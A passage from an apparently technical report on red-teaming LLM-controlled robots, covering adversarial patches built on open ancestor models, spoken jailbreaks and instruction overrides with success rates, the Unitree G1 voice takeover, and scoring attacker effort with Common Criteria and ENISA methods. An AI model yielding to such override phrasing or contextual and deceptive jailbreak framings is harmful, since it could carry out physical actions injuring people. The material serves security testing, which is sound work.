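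RoboGuard's failures give some reason to think that information would help a more persistent attacker. Its second stage always enforces the constraints the first stage produces, so failures occur when a constraint is missing. In some tests, for example, the guardrail had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. An attacker who can read the constraints can look for the missing one directly, without the trial and error needed when only rejections are visible.

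### Patches built on open relatives of a closed model

An attacker who lacks a deployed model's weights can build an adversarial patch using a related model with open weights, then show the patch to the closed model. Robey and colleagues did something similar on the Go2, using spoken prompts and no gradients.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch for this kind of transfer. They observed that a model has to find the robot's own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The patch therefore weakens the model's internal response to the real arm and resembles an arm itself, so that the model plans from the wrong position. Many models share the step of finding the arm, whereas earlier attacks targeted the model's output, which differs a lot between models.

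Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, place a patch under the object whose handling they want to disrupt. They built the patch using FastWAM, a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, built their patch using what they call the ancestor, the public vision-language model from which developers had trained the robot model. The ancestor can describe images but can't control a robot, so they needed no robot model to build the patch.

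The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that failed. Some figures are averages over several task suites or model versions, and the figures from Liu and from Pang are converted from success rates.

| Study | Patch built on | Target | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA-Spatial | The same model | 16 | 27 | 100 |
| | | Three other OpenVLA versions | 29 | 34 | 100 |
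| | | Four UniVLA versions | 5 | 7 | 74 |
| | | Four CronusVLA versions | 8 | 10 | 21 |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | The same model | 5 | 38 | 65 |
| | | LaWAM | 1 | 8 | 58 |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA | 31 | 51 | 67 |
| | | UniVLA | 7 | 32 | 54 |
| | PaliGemma-3B | π0.5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.64 percent when transferring their patch to 11 unseen models, with rates ranging from 12.4 to 100 percent. The patch caused failures almost every time in three of the models, which are versions of the source model trained on other tasks. It also worked well on most versions of UniVLA, which shares an ancestor model with OpenVLA, but had much less effect on CronusVLA. A buyer who knows only the average can't tell whether the patch is likely to work on their robot.

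The random patches are a necessary comparison because any object in view can disturb these models. Random noise accounts for more than half of the increase in failures on FastWAM, the model Liu and colleagues used to build the optimised patch, but very little of the increase on LaWAM. Beyond the effect of random noise, the optimised patch added 27 points on FastWAM and about 50 on LaWAM. On one of the four task suites, it did slightly less damage to FastWAM than random noise did. A tester who looked only at that suite would have badly underestimated what the patch could do to another model.

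Fu and colleagues' results include an even clearer case of a white-box failure rate that isn't an upper bound. Their patch for UniVLA-Goal, built with full access to that model, made it fail in 64 percent of runs. A patch they built with the same method on a sister model, UniVLA-Object, without access to UniVLA-Goal, made UniVLA-Goal fail in 78 percent. On OpenVLA-Spatial, a plain picture of a robot arm caused failures in 66 percent of runs, a higher rate than three of the eight earlier gradient attacks that the team tested.

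Pang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA and UniVLA with a patch built on an ancestor model, which increased failures by 16 and 22 points more than a random patch did. Building the patch with real-world images instead of images from the test environment made hardly any difference, so the attacker didn't need to know the robot's tasks. The choice of model did matter. Against OpenVLA, a patch built on a model with the same language component but a different image component was much weaker, and one built on PaliGemma, which shares neither component, had no more effect than random noise.

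The attack barely affected π0.5, even though Pang and colleagues used the correct ancestor. They suggest that this is because π0.5's developers changed much of the original model during training, and because π0.5 refines its actions over many small steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately. An OpenVLA patch that targeted the predicted actions did more damage to π0.5 than the patch from its own ancestor, raising failures to as much as 17 percent. π0.5 was also vulnerable to the edited instructions that Wu and colleagues tested, so resistance to transferred patches doesn't make a model robust in general.

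A manufacturer that keeps its weights private prevents gradient attacks on the exact model in the robot, but not on a public ancestor of that model. The attacker prepares the patch without querying the target, so query limits and account monitoring can't prevent or detect this step. Concealing which ancestor the product uses would make the attack harder. Pang and colleagues also suggest that testers build one set of patches for each common ancestor and reuse that set on every product derived from the ancestor. They tested their patches only in simulation and on still photographs, so a tester would first have to check that printed copies work on a real robot.

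## Testing a commercial robot through its voice interface

A tester who has bought a voice-controlled robot often can't read its system prompt, see its written plans or send it text. They can only speak to it, listen to the reply and watch what it does. Most people who might misuse the robot are in the same position, so testing by voice is the most direct way to find out what they could make it do. But each query takes far longer than it would on a chatbot, and the tester learns less from it.

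### How speech changes a query

Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, timed how a simulated two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall processes spoken commands. Their system takes about 0.5 seconds to detect that the speaker has finished, 0.8 seconds to transcribe the words, and 1.3 seconds to turn them into walking and turning speeds with a small language model. The robot starts to move about 2.6 seconds after the speaker stops. It carries out each command for three seconds by default before listening for the next one, so an attacker can't run parallel searches such as PAIR's.

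Other systems have similar delays. In *MRPoS* (2026), an interface for directing a robot by speech and pointing, transcription and the language model together took one to two seconds. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), three types of command took between 4.7 and 5.9 seconds, including the robot's movement but not any time spent speaking. The language model in that system sometimes prompts the user for more detail before acting, and the user's answer counts as another target query.

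Speech recognition works well on short commands. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each gave a robot arm 30 spoken commands, and the mean accuracy was 97.9 percent. The only errors were in longer instructions with several steps. Jailbreak prompts are usually long, so a robot will probably transcribe them less accurately than everyday commands.

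Some robots may not record the whole prompt. Singh and Makhabel's system stops recording after 0.8 seconds of silence or after five seconds in total, whichever comes first. Five seconds is enough for about a dozen words at a normal speaking rate. Zhang and colleagues kept BadRobot's prompts short partly because a natural pause between sentences can trigger a reply before the speaker has finished. The planner then receives only a fragment, and the rest of the prompt may reach it as a second query.

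Transcription also removes features that some text attacks depend on, such as line breaks and special symbols, which have no clear spoken form. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, point out that developers design speech recognition to turn noisy sound into the most plausible clean text. Speech recognition therefore tends to replace anything unusual with ordinary words.

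A transcription error doesn't always make a command fail, because the language model may infer what the speaker meant. In *MRPoS*, the model correctly interpreted a transcript that contained "Tish box". A harmful command can likewise succeed even if part of it is transcribed incorrectly.

The attacker also gets less feedback. RoboPAIR's judge and syntax checker read the planner's written response, but a person in front of a robot can observe only its speech and movement. If the robot stays still, the planner may have refused, the speech recognition may have failed, or the plan may have called a function that doesn't exist. An attacker who can't tell these apart doesn't know whether to change the wording or speak more clearly.

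Someone may have to reset the robot and any objects after each attempt. People nearby can hear every attempt, and their speech can affect the robot. Steinberg and Gal studied short safety warnings that make a robot stop work, which is a disruption rather than a jailbreak. The single word "stop" in the audio transcript halted their simulated robot in about 10 percent of cases, averaged over four models and seven defensive system prompts. They supplied the transcripts as text, so this figure doesn't account for speech recognition errors.

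### Query budgets in minutes and hours

Suppose each spoken query takes 30 seconds, which is reasonable for a prompt of about 50 words. The prompt takes 20 seconds to say, and a robot as fast as Singh and Makhabel's would need nearly six more to respond and move, leaving about four seconds before the next attempt. The table also shows the time needed if someone spends two more minutes resetting the scene after every query.

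| Spoken queries | At 30 seconds each | With a two-minute reset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes |

A visitor could plausibly make ten attempts, but 100 would be conspicuous in most public places. At 30 seconds each, a thousand would take a full working day even without resets. One 2026 search against a defended chatbot used about 660,000 queries, which would take 229 days of continuous talking at the same rate.

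These times also limit the tester. A test the size of the RoboPAIR experiments, with 35 searches of up to ten queries each, could take almost three hours on a voice-controlled robot, not counting resets. A report on a voice test should therefore give both the query budget and the average time per query, so that readers can judge whether the attacker it describes would have had enough time with the robot.

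### BadRobot's fixed attacks

Since BadRobot's attacker does no automated search, Zhang and colleagues used three families of fixed attack:

- A contextual jailbreak places the request in a role or fictional setting that still fits the planner's job of controlling a robot.
- A safety misalignment attack exploits planners that refuse in words but still write the harmful action. The attacker adds an instruction about the format of the response.
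- Conceptual deception replaces the harmful wording with a description of ordinary movements that have the same result.

For conceptual deception, Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword each request beforehand. The attacker therefore needs access to a second model, but the robot receives only the reworded request.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests covering physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activities, hateful conduct and sabotage. They also tested 100 jailbreak prompts from five categories, all written by people for chatbots. Every category worked less often than making the harmful requests directly. They attribute this to a conflict between the role the jailbreak gave the model and the system prompt's instruction to act as a robot.

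The first tests used no physical robot and counted the actions the planner wrote. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful action.

| Planner | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25 | 83 | 66 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24 | 40 | 36 | 58 |
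| Yi-vision | 49 | 79 | 65 | 74 |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are of little use for predicting how a current product would respond, but the differences between the rows are still informative. Of the three attacks, the contextual jailbreak was the best on GPT-4-turbo and the worst on GPT-4o. The manufacturer of a commercial robot might change the planner without telling anyone, and an attack that had worked well might then work badly. An attacker who doesn't know which planner the robot uses could try one prompt from each family, which takes three queries per task. If a tester counts any success among the three, the result is an ASR@3 and isn't comparable with a single column of the table.

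The system prompt also makes it easy for the planner to write a harmful action, because it includes a general-purpose function for tasks that are not on the robot's list. The planner can therefore write an action that the arm cannot perform. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers overestimate the physical risk if they treat the absence of a refusal as a physical success, so the tests on real arms are better evidence.

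Zhang and colleagues ran those tests on a UR3e arm from Universal Robots and a myCobot 280-Pi from Elephant Robotics, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. They took five requests from each of the seven categories, giving 35 evaluations per attack. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57 percent of evaluations on average, equivalent to 24 of 35. Direct requests succeeded in 22.85 percent, or 8 of 35.

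The three attacks averaged 71 percent on the same planner without a robot, so moving to speech and physical arms appears to have made little difference. But the robot result of 24 out of 35 (69 percent) is compatible with a true rate from about 51 to 83 percent, so the success rate may have dropped substantially or not at all. The robot result is also a single average, so it doesn't show which family of attack worked best when spoken.

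Both arms are commercial products, but Zhang and colleagues built the voice-controlled system in the laboratory. They connected the arms to Baidu's speech recognition, GPT-4-turbo, a speech synthesiser and a depth camera, and wrote the system prompt. The experiment shows that people can jailbreak a system of this kind by voice, but not that either manufacturer sells a robot with the same weakness.

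The paper is also inconsistent about who could carry out the attack. In the threat model, the attacker is an ordinary user, but according to the ethics statement, the attack requires expert-level physical access. The ethics statement also lists two conditions for harm, that the robot lacks basic safety monitoring and that suitable objects are within its reach. A test on a finished product should record whether each condition holds, since both could determine whether a successful jailbreak leads to injury.

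### What RIPA tested by audio

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) studied attacks that reach a robot's planner through its sensors. Its largest experiment had 100 runs per attack variant on each of five language models, but it didn't use audio. The audio experiment had 30 runs per variant on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which controlled a simulated wheeled robot.

A synthetic voice read each instruction, and the speech recognition program Whisper transcribed the recording once. Dorzhiev then sent that transcript to the planner in all 30 runs. An attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B instead of zone A. Neither destination was harmful, so a successful attack diverted the robot from one permitted task to another, which is not a jailbreak under the definition from Mia and colleagues. The test is still useful evidence about what happens to spoken adversarial instructions.

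The table compares the audio results with the same model's results in the larger experiment. The word error rate measures how much the transcript differs from the original text.

| Type of instruction | Word error rate | Success without audio, 100 runs | Success by audio, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request to override earlier instructions | 16.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Override that imitates a system message | 40.0% | 93% | 100% |
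| Override inside formatting markers | 91.7% | 61% | 96.7% |

Whisper turned the formatting markers in the third instruction into ordinary words, which left little of the original structure. The planner still acted on the request in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run failed because the response exceeded the eight-second limit.

The badly transcribed instruction succeeded more often than the accurate text. Timeouts explain part of the difference, since 15 of the 100 runs without audio timed out. Among the runs that finished in time, the instruction succeeded in 61 of 85 without audio and in all 29 with it. Removing the markers may have made the request easier to follow. But Dorzhiev didn't design the experiments for this comparison, and the audio result depends on a single transcript. A tester can conclude that an attack can succeed despite a high word error rate, but not that speech generally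 makes attacks stronger.

Reusing the transcript was a sensible way to isolate the planner's behaviour, but it means the 30 runs don't measure how often speech recognition would succeed in a real room. Measuring that would require speaking or playing the prompt again for each run, with realistic noise and at a realistic distance.

The third instruction also shows why repeated runs are important. Dorzhiev reports that it succeeded in all five runs of one sample, but in only 61 of 100 runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, five successes in a row occur about one time in twelve. The outcomes varied even with the model's temperature set to zero, because models hosted on company servers aren't perfectly repeatable.

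Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per variant. On a voice-controlled robot, this would take 50 minutes for one prompt, or nearly six hours for seven tasks with one prompt each. Few testers will do that for every prompt, so a report based on fewer runs needs to give the number of runs and a confidence interval.

### Voice attacks on robots people can buy

Published evidence on finished products is mostly demonstrations. Choi mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to make the Thermonator, a Go2-based robot dog with a flamethrower, fire at him. The robot may have obeyed a plain request, which would be a serious safety failure but not a jailbreak.

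The best-supported recent case involves a humanoid robot from Unitree, which also makes the Go2. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that they had jailbroken the robot's language-model agent with one spoken or typed sentence. They then used the agent to run their own code with root privileges, which give full control of the robot's operating system. According to heise's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, the robot was a G1, which uses a ChatGPT model to interpret voice commands. The researchers say Unitree has sold more than 50,000 of them.

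This attack combined persuasion with a software flaw. The sentence got the model to issue a system command, which the robot's software then ran with full privileges. If the software had accepted only a fixed list of movement functions, the same sentence might have worked on the model without giving the attacker control of the operating system, which removes the need for further persuasion.

heise also describes a demonstration in which a G1 punched a test dummy in response to a codeword. This may sound like a voice jailbreak, but the researchers had modified the robot's firmware to make it possible. Someone who counted the punch as evidence that the language model would agree to hit people would be misreading the demonstration.

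Reports of a voice takeover at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, are less detailed. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a short trade-press item, reports that developers took control of robots through voice commands or wireless links and that compromised robots spread attacks to others. It doesn't distinguish the effects of the voice commands from those of the wireless links. Robots can spread an attack without persuasion, as with the Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree models described in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

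*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) gives a first-hand account of another demonstration. Qu, who works for the security company Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, and the robot rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. The article describes a remote takeover followed by direct control of the motors and doesn't mention a voice command, so it can't be used to confirm the GEEKCon reports.

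None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or a success rate. The talk in Hamburg is good evidence that a spoken sentence can compromise a product on sale, but one success could have followed one attempt or hundreds. Robey and colleagues' 2024 tests on the Go2 are more useful for estimating a success rate because they include counts, although they concern an older product.

Anyone testing a newer robot should record how each harmful action came about. If the planner called a function the manufacturer provided, the attack succeeded by persuasion. If the robot ran a command outside its action interface, the report should also describe the software flaw and either exclude the result from the ordinary jailbreak rate or give the rate with and without it.

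### Offline rehearsal and the limits of a voice-only test

The time each spoken query takes seriously limits an attacker only if they have to search for a jailbreak prompt on the robot itself. An attacker who can build a reasonable surrogate can search on that and speak only the finished prompt to the robot, as Robey's team did with the Go2.

Suppose a query to the surrogate takes five seconds and the attacker runs 30 conversations in parallel. A thousand queries would take less than three minutes, while speaking them to the robot would take more than eight hours. The owner also can't hear the search, and nobody has to reset a scene.

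A hypothetical example shows how much a voice-only test could miss. Suppose two attackers each speak to the robot for five minutes and make ten attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the first attacker improvises prompts that each have a 2 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent. If the second attacker uses ten prompts prepared offline that each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 97 percent.

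Real prompts are unlikely to be independent. If they all depend on a feature that the surrogate has and the robot lacks, they may all fail together. The quality of the surrogate therefore matters, and the attacker may first have to extract the system prompt or the name of the model from the robot to build a good one.

RIPA's audio experiment shows that testers can also rehearse spoken prompts without a physical robot. Dorzhiev produced the transcripts with a synthetic voice and a public speech recognition program. Testers can use a similar setup to find prompts that are too long or that transcription distorts before using the robot. The robot's own microphone and recognition software may behave differently, so only a spoken test on the robot can confirm the result.

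A test confined to speech fairly simulates a passer-by who has ten minutes and no preparation. The result is misleading if a manufacturer presents it as the risk from anyone who can talk to the robot, because a prepared attacker can use the same voice interface.

### A procedure for the spoken test

Ideally, a tester would run the same tasks twice, once with improvised or fixed prompts and once with prompts from an offline search. The difference between the two success rates shows how much preparation helped. In both cases, the tester needs to set the budget beforehand and keep the following records.

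1. Record the starting conditions, including the robot's software version, the language, the distance from the microphone, the background noise and the account or phone that controls the robot. Note whether the robot distinguishes its owner's voice from other people's. In Steinberg and Gal's simulations, false warnings worked more often when the operator's commands also arrived as audio than when they came through a separate text channel.
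2. Clear the conversation history before each trial, and put the robot and objects back in the same positions. If the robot has no way of clearing its history, say so and note the order of the trials.
3. Keep separate counts of spoken, surrogate and probing queries. A result might read "five of seven tasks within ten spoken queries each, after up to 50 surrogate queries per task".
4. Write down the intended words, the robot's transcript if it is available, the spoken reply and the movement. Mark any prompt that the robot misheard or cut off, and any attempt to which it didn't respond. These all count towards the spoken budget, since a real attacker would also have used up an attempt. If the robot doesn't show its transcript, a recording can help the tester identify likely mishearings but can't confirm them.
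5. Repeat each finished prompt a fixed number of times and report every outcome. The tester should say the prompt again each time, because replaying one transcript tests only the planner. A recording played through a loudspeaker keeps the pronunciation constant, while a live speaker gives a better idea of what an ordinary attacker would achieve.
6. Make the plain request by voice as many times as the attack, under the same conditions.

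The tester also needs a way to stop the robot without speaking to it. Steinberg and Gal found that system prompts which made a model less responsive to false warnings also made it less responsive to real ones, so a shouted warning may not stop the robot.

A log of mishearings lets a tester separate the success rate of the spoken attack from the success rate once the robot has heard the prompt correctly. Suppose a tester says one finished prompt ten times. The robot transcribes it correctly eight times and performs the harmful action in six of those. It cuts the prompt off once and mishears it once, and does nothing harmful either time. The success rate is 60 percent across all ten attempts and 75 percent across the eight correct transcriptions. The first rate estimates what an attacker could expect in that room. The second is closer to a measure of the planner's own weakness, which a better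 microphone or a quieter room would expose more fully.

The same log helps explain failures. If a prompt works on the surrogate but fails ten times on the robot despite correct transcripts, the surrogate was probably a poor match or a guardrail intervened. If the robot transcribed all ten attempts incorrectly, the test shows very little about whether the planner would refuse the prompt.

A prompt needs enough repeats even if it succeeds every time, because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent, and ten in ten with one as low as 69 percent. Running one prompt for each of seven tasks, ten times each, takes 35 minutes at 30 seconds per query, plus any time for resets. This is manageable for a commercial test and much less work than searching for the prompts by voice.

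## Stating the attacker's effort in a report

Suppose two people each speak ten prompts to the same home robot, and each gets it to perform one harmful action. The first is a guest who copied the prompts from a web forum that morning, which anyone could have done. The second is a security specialist who spent three weeks on the prompts, bought another robot to practise on and sent thousands of queries to a surrogate. The guest spoke in front of the owner, who could have switched the robot off at any point, while the specialist waited until the house was empty. Both attacks succeeded within ten target queries, but few people could have carried out the specialist's.

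A test report therefore has to describe the attacker's preparation, skill, equipment and chance of being noticed, as well as the number of queries. Laboratories that certify secure products have a method for this that they call attack potential.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores five factors and adds the scores.

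| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 2 or 3 more points for each extra month, reaching 17 at six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
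| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. The knowledge factor depends on how tightly the developer controls the information. The developer shares restricted information with partners under a confidentiality agreement, and only a few individuals have critical information.

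The window of opportunity is the access an attack needs. It counts as easy if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if they need less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies. Standard equipment includes downloads and simple scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build, and includes more extensive attack programs.

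A lower total is worse for the manufacturer because the attack requires less potential. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with Basic potential could succeed. The next levels are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

In the official worked example, an attacker guesses a code at a terminal. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits the attacker to about one guess a minute, so the attack takes around 42 hours. Speech similarly limits how fast an attacker can query a robot, so a query count there can also be converted into a time.

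This attack scores a total of 1 under Common Criteria, for elapsed time. But the example describes access as easy, which adds a point, so a strict evaluator could arrive at 2. The evaluator could even arrive at 5, because 42 hours is more than the single day that easy access allows. All three totals are in the lowest band, so the disagreement doesn't change the rating here, but it shows that even a simple case leaves a lot of room for judgement.

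The methodology warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal on the British Standards Institution's website for a new international standard, argues that evaluators can't apply the table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It would restate the factors in terms that researchers already use, such as black-box or white-box access, processor time and the minimum number of queries, and it suggests that researchers give a value for each factor in their papers.

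That standard is still in development. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) lists it among the projects the working group has started, and it mainly covers image recognition, not robots that take spoken commands. ISO (2026) has published a new edition of its own version of the general methodology. Anyone who scores a robot attack today is adapting a method built for other products, and should state which edition they used and why they gave each score.

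### Scoring a spoken prompt and a printed patch

In the first of two example attacks, the attacker questions a home robot until it reveals its system prompt. They then run a published search program on a surrogate for a few days and speak the prompt it produces to the robot.

In the second case, the target is a robot arm that runs a vision-language-action model with public weights. The attacker writes a program that uses gradients to design a patch, as Han and colleagues did. They print the patch, adjust it on their own robot arm, and leave it in view of the target's camera. The table uses the 2022 values.

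| Factor | Spoken prompt | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1: a few days | 4: the gradient search may take only minutes, but adjusting the print to real cameras and lighting could take up to a month |
| Expertise | 3: proficient, since the search method is published | 6: expert, since the attacker has to adapt a method to a new model |
| Knowledge of the target | 0: the robot reveals its system prompt in conversation | 0: the weights are public |
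| Window of opportunity | 1: less than a day with the robot | 1: one short visit, and one other arm to practise on |
| Equipment | 0: a laptop and paid access to a model | 4: an extensive program that the attacker has to write |
| Total | 5 (Basic) | 15 (Moderate) |

The first column gives zero points for knowledge because the attacker got the system prompt by talking to the robot, and the elapsed time already includes those conversations. Adding points for knowledge would count the same barrier twice. The manufacturer might object that the prompt counts as sensitive information, worth 7 points, if it shares the prompt only within certain teams. Those points would raise the total to 12, or Enhanced-Basic.

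O'Donoghue (2026) chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, he raises the same question about software attacks in general, asking whether reverse engineering removes the need for a separate knowledge score. A tester can avoid the dispute by stating how the attacker obtained the information and how long it took.

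The patch score depends even more on the details. If the attack needed weights that only a few employees could access, the knowledge factor would add 11 points and the total would be 26, or Beyond High. An attacker who built the patch on a public ancestor of the model would avoid those points, but the patch might rarely work. A report should therefore give the score beside the success rate of the same version of the attack.

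The practice arm adds nothing to the equipment score because the method counts copies of the product under "window of opportunity". O'Donoghue puts the limit for standard equipment at €10,000, so a graphics processor and a printer could both qualify. The four equipment points are for the program. If someone else published a program that worked on this model, a proficient person could download it and finish within a week. The patch would then score 5, the same as the spoken prompt.

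### What a single total hides

Once the patch program is public, the two attacks have the same score but require different physical access. One attacker has to speak within range of the microphone, and the other has to get a printed sheet in front of the camera. Switching off voice control would stop only the first attack.

Higher totals can be just as misleading. An attack that needs a month of access to the robot and nothing else scores 14, with 10 points for the access and 4 for the elapsed time. An attack also scores 14 if the robot is freely accessible but an expert has to work for a month with specialised equipment. In a family home, the first attack is hard for an outsider but easy for someone who lives there, while living there doesn't help with the second. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell which people pose a risk.

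Adding points also implies that strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another. Common Criteria acknowledges that this is sometimes true, since an expert can work faster than a novice, but some barriers stop an attack completely. The methodology accounts for one such barrier with the entry "none" under window of opportunity, which rules out an attack whatever its other scores. Its example is an attacker who needs two weeks in a building where regular patrols would discover them sooner.

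The total makes sense when a laboratory has to decide whether a product passes, because a threshold set in advance prevents the manufacturer from pointing to whichever barrier looks highest after the test. Most robot jailbreak studies don't end in a pass or a fail, so they gain little from the total and lose information by giving it alone. They should report the five factor levels with reasons, and add the total only if a reader needs it. Common Criteria already allows developers to describe their assumed attacker factor by factor.

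Scoring the steps of an attack separately can make the whole attack look easier than it is. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of an Android phone's processor that exploited four vulnerabilities in turn. Finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points, although successful remote attacks of this kind are rare and nearly always need several vulnerabilities. Common Criteria warns of the opposite mistake, where each weakness looks hard to exploit alone but the whole attack is easier because exploiting one weakness helps with another. The spoken takeover of Unitree's humanoid involved both manipulating the model and exploiting a software flaw, so a tester would need to list both steps and score the complete attack.

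O'Donoghue also names AI agents as a new issue for the time factor. An agent that builds the surrogate and runs the search overnight might reduce a week of human work to an hour of supervision, but the number of queries could stay the same or rise. Reports should therefore give the attacker's working hours and the machine's running time separately.

### Discovery effort and reuse effort

The general methodology scores finding an attack and carrying it out as one effort, but *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scores them separately. The identification phase ends with a script that explains the attack step by step. The exploitation phase assumes that a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the product. For a robot jailbreak, the first phase corresponds to discovery effort (what it takes to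 find a working attack) and the second to reuse effort (what it takes to repeat a known one).

The second attacker usually needs less time and skill, because the script already contains what the first had to work out. On a smartcard, they may still need expensive equipment, which can add up to 8 points to the exploitation score. A jailbreak prompt needs no such equipment, because the text is both the instructions and the attack. Until someone publishes the prompt, every other attacker has to find their own. After that, a person with no skill can reuse it by reading it aloud, which takes a minute or two near the robot.

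On ENISA's scale, the spoken prompt in the example scores 5 for identification and 0 for exploitation. The patch scores 11 and 2, where the 2 points are for a printer. The separate exploitation scores show that both attacks are easy to repeat, but ENISA adds each attack's two scores together. Any total below 16 gets no rating, so the two attacks, with totals of 5 and 13, end up in the same category. O'Donoghue complains that evaluators, having few established alternatives, apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for.

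The difference between the two kinds of effort matters more as the number of robots grows. If discovery takes $D$ hours and each reuse takes $R$ hours, attacking $n$ identical robots takes an average of

$$\frac{D}{n} + R$$

hours per robot. With 40 hours of discovery and two minutes of reuse, the first robot takes just over 40 hours. Across a thousand robots, the average is 4.4 minutes. A patch that takes 150 hours to develop and half an hour to put in place would average 39 minutes, and most of that time is reuse. Making discovery harder protects the first few robots, but protecting a whole product line also requires measures that make reuse harder.

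Reuse effort can rise again after publication. The manufacturer may update the planner or block the known wording, and O'Donoghue notes that connected devices receive patches much more often than smartcards do. The prompt's success may also depend on the planner's earlier conversation or on what is in the room. ENISA calls full sharing between attackers a worst case, since rival criminals may keep their methods to themselves. A tester can measure reuse effort directly by giving the finished prompts to a colleague who took no part in the search, and recording how long the colleague takes and how often the prompts work.

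### Expert hours, money and attempts

Researchers who test language models have started to report effort in working hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Specialists looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took them 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

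The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a publicly known attack on the first model, while the 7 hours covered developing a new one for the second, so the two times measure different kinds of work. The gap is still good evidence that the second model was better defended, assuming the specialists would have used a public attack if one had worked. But if someone published the new jailbreak, attacking the second model could take only minutes until its developer responded.

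The hours also depend on who does the work. The institute's specialists drew on two years of testing, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. Each figure comes from one search on one model, so another team might have taken half the time or twice as long. Robot testers should report the experience of the people involved and whether their hours produced a prompt for one task or for all of them.

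More recently, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's safeguards on malicious cyber requests. According to *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report in The Decoder, OpenAI then updated those safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to defences that users may never have had. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* showed that, on a robot, the guardrail can matter more than anything the attacker does. An effort figure needs the model version, the date and a list of the active defences.

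A report can also state the attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

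That $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak, and a better attack might reduce it. A price also has the same drawback as a total score, because $14,000 of specialist labour and $14,000 of computing exclude different people. For a robot, the price may leave out the most important barrier if the attacker first has to get into someone's home.

Some developers also give attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A report needs both these rates, which show how much repeated attempts help an attacker whose preparation stays the same, and expert hours, which show how much preparation it took to reach a working attack. On a voice-controlled robot, 100 attempts at each of 40 tasks would take more than 33 hours at 30 seconds per attempt, so rates at 1, 5 and 20 attempts are more practical and closer to what a visitor could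 do.

### Refused queries and the cost of avoiding them

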